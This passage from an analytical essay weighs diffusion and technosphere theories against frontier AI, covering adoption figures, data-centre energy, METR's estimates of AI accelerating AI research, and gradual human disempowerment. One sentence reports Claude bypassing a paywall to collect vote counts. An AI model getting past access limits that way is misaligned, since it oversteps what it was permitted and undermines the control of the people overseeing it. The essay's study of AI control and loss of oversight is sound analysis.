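This view closely resembles the transition model, although Narayanan and Kapoor adapted it from the theory of how innovations diffuse, not from the Twente school. It has no levels and doesn't explain how an old regime breaks down, but it gives clearer guidance on where to steer. In their guide, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so governments need to worry less about how fast laboratories develop it. They also want many of the limits on AI's power to lie outside the AI system, where the system can't remove them by improving its own design, such as a rule that a doctor must sign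 every prescription.

The argument is partly a prescription, which makes it hard to test. If societies gave up control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could say either that their forecast had failed or that people had ignored their advice. But they do make some checkable claims. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI agents soon outperform people at virtually everything, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor said that 2027 would look much like 2025.

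Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks much of the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up the creation of its successors. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think their case depends on it. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway, because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived.

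By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurred. In November Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards one. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They have moved from setting aside the possibility of a discontinuity to watching for it. That is sensible, but their forecast of slow change now holds only if an event they can't rule out doesn't happen.

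The LessWrong critic disputes an earlier step in the reasoning, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection is logically sound, since AI's effects could resemble electricity's in the first decade and differ greatly in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also requires that the bottlenecks hold as AI improves, and history can support that claim only for technologies that did not themselves do research or office work.

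### A billion users and few results

AI use has grown very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company, roughly one person in seven worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their guide that ChatGPT took about a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and suggested that it had run out of curious early users. The growth since then counts against that suggestion.

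Their stronger point is that "deployment is not diffusion". Someone counted as a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically, without hundreds of millions of people having to change their habits. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore product decisions that a developer can reverse overnight, unlike licensing laws or the training of doctors.

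Evidence from inside organisations fits the slow view better. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, an article in Fortune, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results, and blames the way companies are organised. Randall (2026), in *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist*, reports research in which business uptake lagged behind public claims about AI. "Results" is a vague term, since a company can save its staff hours of work without any change in its profits. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by measurement alone. Herrera warns about this same gap between expected and realised productivity.

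Figures for the classic cases measured more than whether a technology was used. For electric motors in American factories, for instance, they measured the share of power that the motors supplied. A comparable figure for AI would be the share of a company's work that people have reorganised around it. AI appears to be spreading much faster than electricity did when we count users, but at a fairly ordinary pace when we count companies with results.

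Some historians are comfortable seeing generative AI as an ordinary technology. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the text of remarks to a meeting of intellectual historians, held that people are taking it up "in the most normal way imaginable". This may well be correct for everyday use in 2026. But four years of slow reorganisation are compatible with a transition that takes ten years or forty, so the forecast of decades still depends mostly on the analogy with earlier technologies.

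### Where the mapping strains

Established technology companies finance their potential challengers in AI. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. The builders of sailing ships, by contrast, did not finance the steamers that replaced them. A challenger that gets its money and computing power from established companies is not well protected from them, and they have little reason to pay for a version of AI that would ruin their business.

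Transition scholars can answer that incumbents sometimes reorient themselves, as the German utilities did when offshore wind became attractive. This describes the large technology companies well. It also weakens the model's usual advice to nurture niches, because a government that subsidises AI as a promising newcomer may be subsidising some of the most powerful companies in the existing regime. Whether a company is an incumbent also depends on the sector, since Google is one in computing but still largely an outsider in medicine.

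AI also enters many regimes at once. Steam entered mines, mills, railways and ships too, but engineers had to build a suitable engine for each. A single update to a frontier model can reach hospitals, law firms and schools on the same day. Herrera deals with this by enlarging the regime to cover all these sectors. This captures their shared dependence on a few suppliers, but none of finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity is a niche. If a regime covers nearly everything, little outside it could grow to replace it, so the transition model loses its main explanation of change.

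The other answer is multi-system interaction, which keeps the sectors separate and studies the links between them. For instance, data centres raise demand for electricity, and medical liability affects which products AI companies build. This seems the better answer, since the different speeds of medicine and software are among the best evidence for the transition model.

The levels themselves are harder to keep apart. AI can be the niche, the regime or part of the landscape, depending on what the analyst has chosen to study:

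| Object of study | Niche | Regime | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research before 2012 | Neural networks | Other methods, such as hand-written rules | Cheaper chips and more data online |
| The AI industry today | Models for narrow purposes that need little computing power | Ever-larger general-purpose models | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Medicine today | AI that prescribes under supervision | Licensing, liability and approval rules | Ageing populations, and frontier AI itself |

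Frontier AI appears in the last row as landscape because no hospital can influence what next year's models will be able to do. Geels answers that the levels are analytical and that the object of study must be chosen first. This works as long as the analyst keeps to one row, but sellers have a reason to switch rows. A company can present AI as a fragile newcomer when it asks for light regulation, and as an unstoppable outside force when a hospital hesitates to buy.

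The speed of frontier AI's spread causes the most practical difficulty for the transition model, but its defenders can fairly make two replies. First, neural networks took more than 50 years to leave their niche, so only their diffusion has been unusually fast. Second, transition scholars already expect a trade-off between speed and depth. Chatbots, for example, spread quickly partly because office workers could start using them without anyone reorganising the office.

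Neither reply gives a government more time. Seven years passed between Germany's Feed-In Law and the utilities' attempt to weaken it, which gave a turbine industry time to gain political allies. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The transition model also lacks formal models that could anticipate when a new regime will overtake an old one, as *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* points out.

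Recursive self-improvement would let laboratories produce new models faster, but it would not automatically speed up drug trials, court cases or the training of doctors. A government relying on the transition model would have its best chance of steering the change in sectors like medicine, where products need approval before wide use. In software, where almost nobody needs approval, the new arrangements might be in place before a legislature had finished its first hearings.

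## The technosphere model: Haff's case that large technology runs itself

Peter Haff wants to describe cities, banks and power lines without first asking what anyone intended, much as a geologist can describe tides and currents without following any single drop of water. In *Technology as a geological phenomenon* (2014), he traces the idea to an attempt to describe the Anthropocene in physical terms. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) gives six rules for how people and large technological systems affect each other. He developed the rules on a blog in 2018 and returned to them in the 2023 handbook entry.

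Haff argues that people, seen from outside, are parts of the technosphere. His main evidence is the growth of the human population from perhaps 10 million before technology to 7.2 billion in 2014. He infers that about 999 in every 1,000 people alive owe their existence to technological systems. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, accounts for about 40% of the protein in the world's diet. A few hermits leave the technosphere, but billions of people could not do so and still feed themselves.

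The technosphere also depends on people, whom Haff calls essential but subordinate. He accepts that engineers design turbines and legislators write laws, but denies that anyone designed the whole, which grew "with only piecemeal planning". On his blog, *Being Human in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2018), he calls the belief that human agency drives the modern world the "Anthropocene Illusion". He thinks the illusion is useful in daily life because it connects what people want with what they do about it.

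The population figures show how much people depend on technology as a whole, but not that they depend on every part of it. Haff separates essentials such as food and water from luxuries such as bath powder and steak knives. A government that closed the fertiliser plants would cause a famine, but it could ban bath powder without serious harm.

### Six rules

All of Haff's rules concern size. Physicists use the term coarse graining for choosing how much detail to include in a description. An engineer can describe traffic as bolts and wheels, as individual cars, or as the number of cars per kilometre of road, and the best choice depends on the problem. Haff divides the surroundings of any system into things much smaller than it, things about its size and things much larger. For a person, examples are a transistor, another person and a city.

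Under Haff's rule of inaccessibility, a large system cannot act directly on a part much smaller than itself. Someone who tries to pick up a single cell of a leaf ends up holding the leaf. Similarly, an insurance company reaches a customer through something of the customer's size, such as a letter cancelling the policy. Haff thinks this misleads people about causes, since they notice letters, salesmen and police officers far more readily than the systems behind them.

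Under Haff's rule of impotence, most individuals cannot significantly change how a large system behaves. One complaint rarely alters a bureaucracy's policy, and an accident closes a highway only briefly. Haff reasons that an organisation that reacted strongly to everyone in it would change course at random and could not do its work. He allows for exceptions in tightly connected systems. In 2003, for example, some power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

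Under the rule of control, a person cannot control a technological system that has more ways of behaving than the person has. A captain can control a warship because its designers suppressed most of the ways it could misbehave and gave the captain a simple set of commands. The technosphere had no designer to do this, so in Haff's view there is no place from which anyone could command it.

Under the rule of reciprocity, people can deal directly only with systems of about their own size. People designed the cars and phones they handle all day, so they can easily assume that people also control the road and phone networks. The rule of reciprocity already includes the rules of inaccessibility and impotence, so Haff admits that his six rules are logically only four.

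Under the rule of performance, most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going, such as holding a job, paying taxes or raising children. Under its counterpart, the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and do that work. *3.5 The Rule of Provision* (Haff, 2018) uses a university as an example. Students attend classes, pay fees and sit examinations because they want an education, and the university can remove those who refuse. Haff applies the same analysis to a shirt button, which holds the shirt together while the shirt supplies strong thread and a buttonhole of the right size.

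Together, these two rules can produce growth. Smartphones created a market for apps, which gave people new reasons to own a phone and gave some of them new jobs. Haff says that technology creates its own niches in this way and then expands into them. Geels, by contrast, uses "niche" mostly for spaces that people deliberately protect.

Haff calls all these rules "regulative". In *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules* (Haff, 2018), he says they state what must be true of any organised system that lasts, whatever it is made of. They describe what happens without giving the causes, and they apply to humans and buttons alike. He adds that they would still apply if AI networks became a major component of the technosphere.

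Rules this general are difficult to refute, but also difficult to use. A government cannot use a rule that applies to both a shirt and a planet to predict which of its laws will work. Haff largely accepts this, saying that most questions about a specific system require rules for that kind of system, such as supply and demand for an economy. When a reader of the blog recommended a mathematical theory of collective behaviour that physicists had applied to lasers, Haff replied that turning the technosphere into mathematics was "a tough game", because nobody understands its parts or their interactions well enough.

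A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike inanimate parts such as buttons, can organize, for example in trade unions. Haff knows that people have intentions, but he treats this as an unremarkable property of one kind of part and leaves it out of the basic rules. That is a reasonable way to look for large-scale patterns. But because he sets intentions aside at the start, he cannot use the resulting theory as evidence that they matter little.

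### The power-grid argument

Haff's most concrete argument concerns electricity. If someone at the controls shuts down a large part of a national grid, hospitals switch to emergency generators, water pumps stop and shops cannot take card payments. Automatic equipment reroutes power, and engineers work to restore the lines. Customers complain to ministers, who put pressure on the grid company. If the person at the controls refuses to give way, the police remove him, and the power returns despite his efforts to keep it off. The engineers are doing their jobs and the customers want working fridges, so neither group needs to care about the grid as a whole.

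The company's chief executive or the energy minister would have little more control than the operator, because other people would overrule or replace them too. Haff therefore concludes that the grid is beyond the control of those who seem to be in charge of it. A sympathetic contributor to Technosphere Magazine describes the grid as repairing itself "as if it were autonomous" and points out that people support infrastructure almost from birth. They pay electricity bills, fix their routers and clear storm drains, and millions of them do maintenance for a living.

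This is a convincing argument about shutting down the grid, but it is weaker evidence that technology runs itself. The power comes back because nearly everyone wants it back, so human intentions still determine the result, though no single person's intention does. One operator's failure against everybody else also leaves open what people could do by agreement, which is the main objection of Haff's critics.

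Haff's argument also explains little about which energy sources supply the grid. Germany moved much of its electricity supply to renewables while keeping the power on. Customers defend the service, but most do not care which machines provide it. The machines' owners do care, and German utilities lobbied for their reactors, but owners are a much smaller group than the people who need electricity. The argument therefore works best where a technology has no substitute.

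### Energy and entropy

Energy is central to the technosphere model because every organised activity uses it. A system that could not reliably find energy would have run down long ago, so any large system that has lasted must be good at getting it. Like Darwin's reasoning about species, this explains why the systems that exist today are good at finding energy, but it doesn't show that they will stay that way. Haff agrees that following his rules does not ensure that a system will last, and notes that the technosphere must eventually recycle whatever waste nature can't.

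Haff also expects energy use to grow. He argues that when energy is plentiful, a system has more ways to increase its use than to keep it fixed. To hold a country's consumption constant, for example, somebody would have to match every new factory or air conditioner with an equal saving elsewhere, while growth requires no such coordination.

This growth leads to what Haff calls the Fundamental Dilemma of the Anthropocene. He thinks people need rising energy use to improve health care and to prepare for pandemics, climate change or an asteroid strike. But no system can increase its energy use for ever, and he lists fake news, mass surveillance, new pathogens and cyber weapons among the unwanted side effects that growth spreads. If such problems came faster than people could adapt to them, people could no longer do the work the technosphere needs, and it would collapse. He rejects holding energy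 use steady as a solution because he thinks an unpredictable world will keep requiring innovations that need more energy.

The first half of the dilemma is easier to doubt. Some improvements save energy, such as replacing old light bulbs with LEDs. Haff could reply that people tend to spend the savings on something else that uses energy. That often happens, but how often is an empirical question that his rules can't settle.

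The expectation of growth draws on a more ambitious idea from physics, the principle of maximum entropy production. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do useful work. A power station produces entropy when it burns coal, because the concentrated energy in the fuel ends up as lukewarm air and water. According to the principle, an open system that could settle into several states will tend towards the one that produces entropy fastest. For example, once a pan of water is hot enough, the water starts to circulate, which carries heat upwards faster than still water would.

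*Towards a Pragmatist Thermodynamics of Technosphere Evolution* (2025), which counts Haff among those exploring the approach, applies the principle to technology. It treats work as an intermediate step towards producing entropy, whereas people normally say that they burn fuel to get work done. It illustrates this reversal with Lineweaver's phrase "Food Has Produced Us to Eat It". On this view, people build engines because engines use up fuel that would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

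Haff is more cautious about the principle than some other writers, such as Szerszynski (2019), who presents it in *From tools to technosphere* as something that planetary subsystems follow. Haff admits that the principle is unproven and that it applies to steady states, in which energy flows through a system at a constant rate. The technosphere is not in a steady state, since its energy use keeps rising.

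Given these admissions, the principle is little more than a suggestive comparison. Even a proof of the principle would not show that attempts to limit energy use must fail. A system can settle only into the states available to it. A lid on the pan changes those states, and an effective law might do the same for an economy. To rule that out, Haff would have to show that such laws never last, a question more for historians and political scientists than for physicists.

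### Ashby's law and the rule of control

The rule of control has a firmer basis. Haff took it from the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, published in the 1950s. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. In Haff's version, a controller who faces N different disturbances needs at least N effective responses to keep a system working as desired.

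An example shows what the law does and does not require. An operator has to deal with an electricity surplus of one to eight units. She can see its size, and she can switch off zero, two, four or six units of generation.

| Surplus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units switched off | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Surplus left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

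With four responses to eight disturbances, she can reduce the possible outcomes to two, but no fewer. To end with exactly one unit every time, she would have to switch off a different amount for each of the eight surpluses, and she has only four amounts available. But if the grid can tolerate a surplus of either one or two units, four responses are enough. Haff's requirement of one response per disturbance holds only when just one outcome is acceptable and nothing else absorbs part of the disturbance.

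That last condition matters as well. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) that of disturbances and V(R) that of responses, all on a logarithmic scale. K is the variety that buffering removes without any decision by the controller. The operator faces three bits of disturbance (eight is two to the power of three) and has two bits of response, so at least one bit remains, which means two outcomes. A battery that can soak up the last one or two units would reduce these to a single outcome, with no surplus at all.

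Heylighen and Joslyn say that the popular version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, is not true in general because it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

Steering needs less variety than full control. If any surplus from one to four units is acceptable, the operator needs only two responses, switching off nothing when the surplus is four units or less and switching off four units when it is larger. With a single response, always switching off two units, there would still be eight possible outcomes, from a shortage of one unit to a surplus of six, but the average surplus would fall from 4.5 units to 2.5. Ashby's law limits how narrowly she can confine the outcomes, but not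 how far she can shift them.

Germany's Feed-In Law worked much like the fixed rule. Parliament set one price formula and left thousands of farmers and households to decide where to put turbines. Parliament had little control over the results, but the law changed what the electricity system ran on.

Haff's wording also makes control look harder than Ashby's law does, because he compares a person's behaviours with all the behaviours of a system. Most of what a city does is irrelevant to any particular aim. A minister who wants less sulphur in the air, for example, has to deal with only power stations, ships and a few kinds of factory. She also has a staff, and whether a ministry or an alliance of states can have enough variety is a question for the debate about collective agency.

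The rule still makes a good point about surprises. The operator in the example knows all eight disturbances in advance and can see which one has arrived, but Haff suggests in his 2023 entry that the technosphere has more modes of behaviour than its would-be controllers know about. Having more responses does not help against a disturbance that nobody has thought of. The German solar boom after 2006 was such a surprise, and the government spent years cutting payments in response. Governments can steer under these conditions, but they have to keep correcting course.

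### How far the claim reaches

Haff's wording varies a good deal in strength. In a conversation with the media philosopher Erich Hörl (Hörl and Haff), Haff compares a person to a molecule carried along by a wave. He grants that people have some authority locally, but says "at the large scale the system runs itself". His 2014 paper on the six rules describes people as parts of an uncontrollable system that they serve and can't escape.

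Elsewhere, the same paper more carefully calls the technosphere's dynamics "quasi-autonomous" and presents "autonomous" as shorthand. Haff explains that people can influence the technosphere, but it tends to resist attempts to compromise its function. By function he means extracting energy and using it to keep the system and its parts, including people, going.

Haff denies that anyone can choose a course for the whole technosphere and keep it there, but he does not claim that it is completely independent of human intentions. If it were, people's wants would make no difference to what factories produced or where the money went. Under his rule of provision, however, what the technosphere supplies depends partly on those wants.

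His remarks on leaders also leave room for human choice. Most successful leaders, he says, help a system do what it needs to do anyway, such as finding resources and answering competitors. But he also recognises adversarial leaders, such as Gandhi and Mandela, who oppose the system around them and still change it. He thinks they succeed when some large stress, such as widespread political repression, has already connected many people so tightly that one person's actions can spread through all of them, a condition a leader can't create on demand.

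This brings Haff closer to the transition model than his image of the wave suggests. Geels also expects outside pressure to determine when a challenge to the established order can succeed. Haff speculates that the stresses of climate change might be a first step towards a technosphere that limits itself, as a thermostat limits a heating system. If so, timing would matter in his model too, though he does not say how to recognise the right moment.

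His definition of function also narrows what the model rules out. Haff would expect a cap on the world's total energy use to fail because it would interfere directly with that function. Moving energy from one use to another need not interfere, which leaves room for his proposed compromise of directing growth into fields such as medicine. Since there is nobody to bargain with, the proposal makes more sense as a prediction that policies will meet less resistance if they leave total growth alone. A health minister who accepted that prediction would still have many decisions to make.

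## Frontier AI seen as part of the technosphere

Haff wrote little about AI. He expected his rules to cover it, but he did not work out what they would mean for a laboratory, its staff or its customers. Some later writers connect AI and the technosphere more directly. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk for Our Species?*, compares the technosphere with the Earth's natural spheres and judges that its autonomy is "still in its infancy". Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, hopes that AI will help people manage the technosphere, but elsewhere on his blog he warns that AI will also speed it up and make it more autonomous.

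A good case that frontier AI fits Haff's picture has to combine his rules with other people's arguments and evidence. Haff claims that nobody controls a very large system and that its parts tend to keep it going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may remove one of the main reasons why economies and states look after people, though it does not cite Haff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives evidence that AI now speeds up its own development. None of these sources applies Haff's rules to AI developers, workers and users. Doing so is an extrapolation, and any errors in it are not Haff's.

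### Developers, workers and users

The rule of impotence fits users best. OpenAI has more than a billion users, and one who cancels a subscription has no visible effect on what the company trains next. An office worker who refuses to use the assistant her employer has bought mostly affects her own workload. It is less clear whether the rule applies to developers, because only a few companies train frontier models and a single researcher's idea can change how the next one works. Haff allowed for exceptions in tightly connected systems, and the frontier AI industry is one, since a single update can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day.

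Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied something like the rule to itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and it wants a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. It also doesn't establish Haff's claim, because a change of leader might matter a great deal if the new leader were a year behind or much less careful.

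The rule of performance, under which most people must do some work that keeps the system going, describes AI companies' staff well. The Next Web reports that Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck. The reviewers keep the work moving whatever they think of its purpose. Outside AI companies, an accountant who corrects an AI-written draft helps make the product usable, even if she would have preferred to write the draft herself. The review bottleneck also creates a market for AI that reviews code, much as Haff says smartphones created a market for apps.

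But Haff's rule of performance is about most people, and most people do no work for frontier AI. The majority of the world's population did not use an OpenAI product in any given week of September 2026, and they could still eat and earn a living. Almost nobody in a modern city could do that without electricity. Frontier AI fits the rule only as part of an economy that people cannot leave, and they could still do without frontier AI itself.

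Under the rule of provision, the system must in return give most people the conditions to survive and do their work. AI companies pay their engineers and give them computing power for experiments, and give users answers good enough to bring them back. Workers get the weakest protection. An employer who replaces a translator with a model needs nothing more from the translator and so has no practical reason to provide for him. Haff's rule covers most people, not everyone, so one lost job doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the protection depends on being needed.

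### How much energy AI uses

Haff's claims about energy are easier to check. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of about 0.055 terawatts over the year. Haff put the energy use of the whole technosphere at 17 terawatts.

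| | Terawatt-hours a year | Average terawatts | Share of Haff's 17 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 0.055 | 0.3% |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.7% |
| AI's part of the increase | about 390 | 0.044 | 0.3% |

The comparison is rough because the data-centre figures cover only electricity, whereas Haff's total covers primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose when they burn fuel. If all the electricity came from fuel-burning plants that were 40% efficient, the 2025 share would be about 0.8%. Frontier AI accounts for only part of that share, because data centres also store photographs and process bank payments.

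Measured by energy use, frontier AI is a small part of the technosphere, so this measure cannot support the claim that it is beyond control. But energy use is a poor guide to importance. A city's traffic lights use very little electricity, yet the city would be in trouble without them. Haff's case would be stronger if hospitals, banks and ministries had come to depend on frontier AI so heavily that nobody could withdraw it, but in 2026 few organisations had reorganised much of their work around it.

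The growth figures fit Haff's account better. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the agency's projection for 2030, which means growth of nearly 16% a year. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The total of 1,000 terawatt-hours is the sum of many separate decisions to build rather than a goal anyone chose, and Haff expects energy use to rise in this way.

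The same projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced, and it lists slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can support, so companies will not build all of them. Haff could treat these limits as temporary obstacles that engineers and investors will work around, for instance by building power plants next to the data centres. In the meantime, a particular grid company or regulator decides who gets connected first. While the shortage lasted, a government would have an unusually good opportunity to favour hospitals' computing over a new training site.

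AI may also make parts of the technosphere easier to control. Turner describes electricity grids that take in power from thousands of rooftops and wind farms, where machine learning matches supply to demand faster than human operators could. In Ashby's terms, the software lets operators respond in more ways to more disturbances. This weakens Haff's rule of control, which compares a system with an unaided person. Turner is less hopeful about the planet as a whole, because he thinks there are too few institutions for making global decisions and that people's reluctance to change is a bigger problem than the lack of data.

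### AI that speeds up AI research

A technology that improved itself would be a much better example of Haff's thesis than one that only used more electricity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much this was happening at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

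The estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the evaluators include other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers go faster.

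*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that, if the estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows only at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so the researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, but she calls her figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

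Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but companies also need computing power to test ideas. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

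(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under this equation, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Once he allows for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His version still contains a feedback loop, but part of it depends on purchases that a finance department has to approve and a regulator could limit.

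A small experiment gives more direct evidence that newer models help researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The organisers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and a person took part in every run, so it measured how much AI helps researchers, not whether AI can do research without them.

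Managers and researchers still direct the loop. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Bot Mutiny notes that researchers had seen "signs of life". In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). People led the rest and decided how to divide the computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split that power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

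The human part in AI research is getting smaller. Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Anthropic thinks people will most likely keep setting the direction while AI does more of the work. It also describes a possible future of full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power would limit the pace, according to The Decoder.

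A defender of Haff could accept all this and reply that managers direct the research only as long as they keep it moving, just as the operator in Haff's power-grid argument has real authority until he tries to shut the grid down. METR's findings cannot settle this, because METR measured the speed of the research, not what would happen if someone tried to stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects fast self-improvement to go very badly, but writes, "The labs could choose to stop."

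Managers also need to notice a change before they can respond to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This supports one of Haff's better points, that someone trying to control the system may not know what state it is in.

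Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia. This incident alone does not support Haff's view, because a company can briefly lose control of one agent and still decide what it builds next.

### If the system no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café's customers, for example, can pay for coffee mainly because they earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities.

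AI could weaken each of these ties. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a state that taxes AI profits has less need of productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states" funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can listen less to citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as people and institutions follow their own incentives.

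Reforms in one area can also create problems in another. If governments distributed AI profits to people without jobs, those people would rely on the state for income at a time when it needed their labor and taxes less. A government that later wanted to cut their benefits or rights would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt.

Much of this supports Haff. The drift is large and unplanned, and most of those who contribute to it have sensible reasons, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival. Kulveit and colleagues say institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, which is close to Haff's rule of provision.

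Their argument also seriously threatens that rule, because Haff's technosphere has to keep people alive only while it depends on them to keep running. If AI and robots could do the necessary work, people would still be subordinate, in Haff's terms, but no longer essential. The rule might still hold in its general form, since any lasting system has to maintain the parts it depends on. But those parts could then be chips, power lines and cooling equipment, and the rule would no longer protect people.

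Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, and only the worse one breaks Haff's rule of provision. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over the economy or the state. The rule permits this because it covers survival and the ability to work, but not influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as food and land because AI-run businesses outbid them. The rule is therefore no reason to discount relative disempowerment, which is also the easier outcome to reach.

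The technosphere still needs much physical work. People have to repair pylons after storms, and the shortages holding back data centres are mostly of equipment and grid capacity. The technosphere may therefore need electricians for longer than programmers, whose work AI already does well. This gives societies more time than Anthropic's internal figures suggest, though it would not help programmers much.

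### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism of this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says their scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, regulation and open conflict. He classes the scenarios as technological determinism with some social science added.

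Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party controls companies much more tightly.

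He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. For example, a widespread belief that AI was about to take most jobs might lead to laws that prevented it from doing so.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying, competitors can displace those who hold back, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they spread. They also say people can still intervene, and they propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, but strict determinists would have no reason to propose them.

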